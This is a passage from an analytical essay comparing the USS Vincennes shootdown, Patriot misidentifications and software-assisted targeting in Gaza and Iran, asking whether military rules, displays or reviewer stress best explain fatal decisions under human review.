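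Software can also combine several judgements that people used to make separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that a reviewer who receives only one combined recommendation may be left to decide only whether to trust the system. The adviser on the *Vincennes* could have checked the plane's altitude by glancing at his console, but someone who receives only a name and a recommendation to strike has no equivalent check.

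These accounts of Gaza and Iran do not establish how long reviewers spent on each target, how many they rejected or how often the software was wrong. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether reviewers caught many of its errors.

### Whether the rules decided the outcome

| | *Vincennes* | Patriot | Gaza and Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning | Very little for ballistic missiles, according to Army guidance | Disputed for Gaza, unverified for Iran |
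| What reviewers expected | An Iranian attack | Ballistic missiles | Suspected combatants, in Lavender's case |
| Quality of the display | Right altitude on consoles, but not on the captain's large screens | Wrong identity shown for friendly aircraft | Unverified |
| Responsibility or blame | Official review cleared the captain and mainly blamed Iran | Board criticised software, displays and operating rules | International law holds people responsible, not software |

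Military rules may explain these outcomes better than the mental state of the people on duty does. Before the *Vincennes* shootdown, the regional task force had told crews to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe wrote that Rogers would have had to treat the plane as a possible attacker even if nobody had called it an F-14. A calmer crew with the same instructions might therefore have fired too.

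Rules do not explain everything, though. The frigate *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and belonged to the same task force. One of its crew suggested that the plane was carrying pilgrims, and another judged it no threat to their ship. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the plane was not heading straight for it, so comparing the two ships can't separate the effect of stress from the effect of danger.

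The Army and Navy also had different policies for very similar technology. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army favoured the system's decisions and the Navy favoured human ones. Each policy ended in at least one disaster, so putting people in charge was not enough to prevent a fatal mistake.

Rules can also affect a reviewer's state of mind by determining which mistake he will have to answer for. After an Iraqi jet hit another American ship, the *Stark*, in 1987, the Navy told captains they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their crews. Fogarty listed the *Stark* among the influences on Rogers's decision. Under the responsibility account, a captain with those instructions would fear failing to fire more than firing at the wrong plane.

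Early reports blamed the *Vincennes* crew. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* describes leaks that attributed the disaster to sailors misreading the radar data. But Crowe's review found no culpable conduct, and the U.S. Department of Defense withdrew the one administrative censure Crist had issued. Crowe had released the inaccurate first account, though, so he was not a fully independent judge of how much the crew's errors mattered.

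The reviewing officers proposed changes that addressed several explanations for the shootdown. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist suggested a programme to study and manage stress, and ordered a correction to the rule about aircraft from Iran. If Crowe was right that Rogers would have fired even without the false reports, correcting the rule was the most likely of the three changes to prevent another shootdown.
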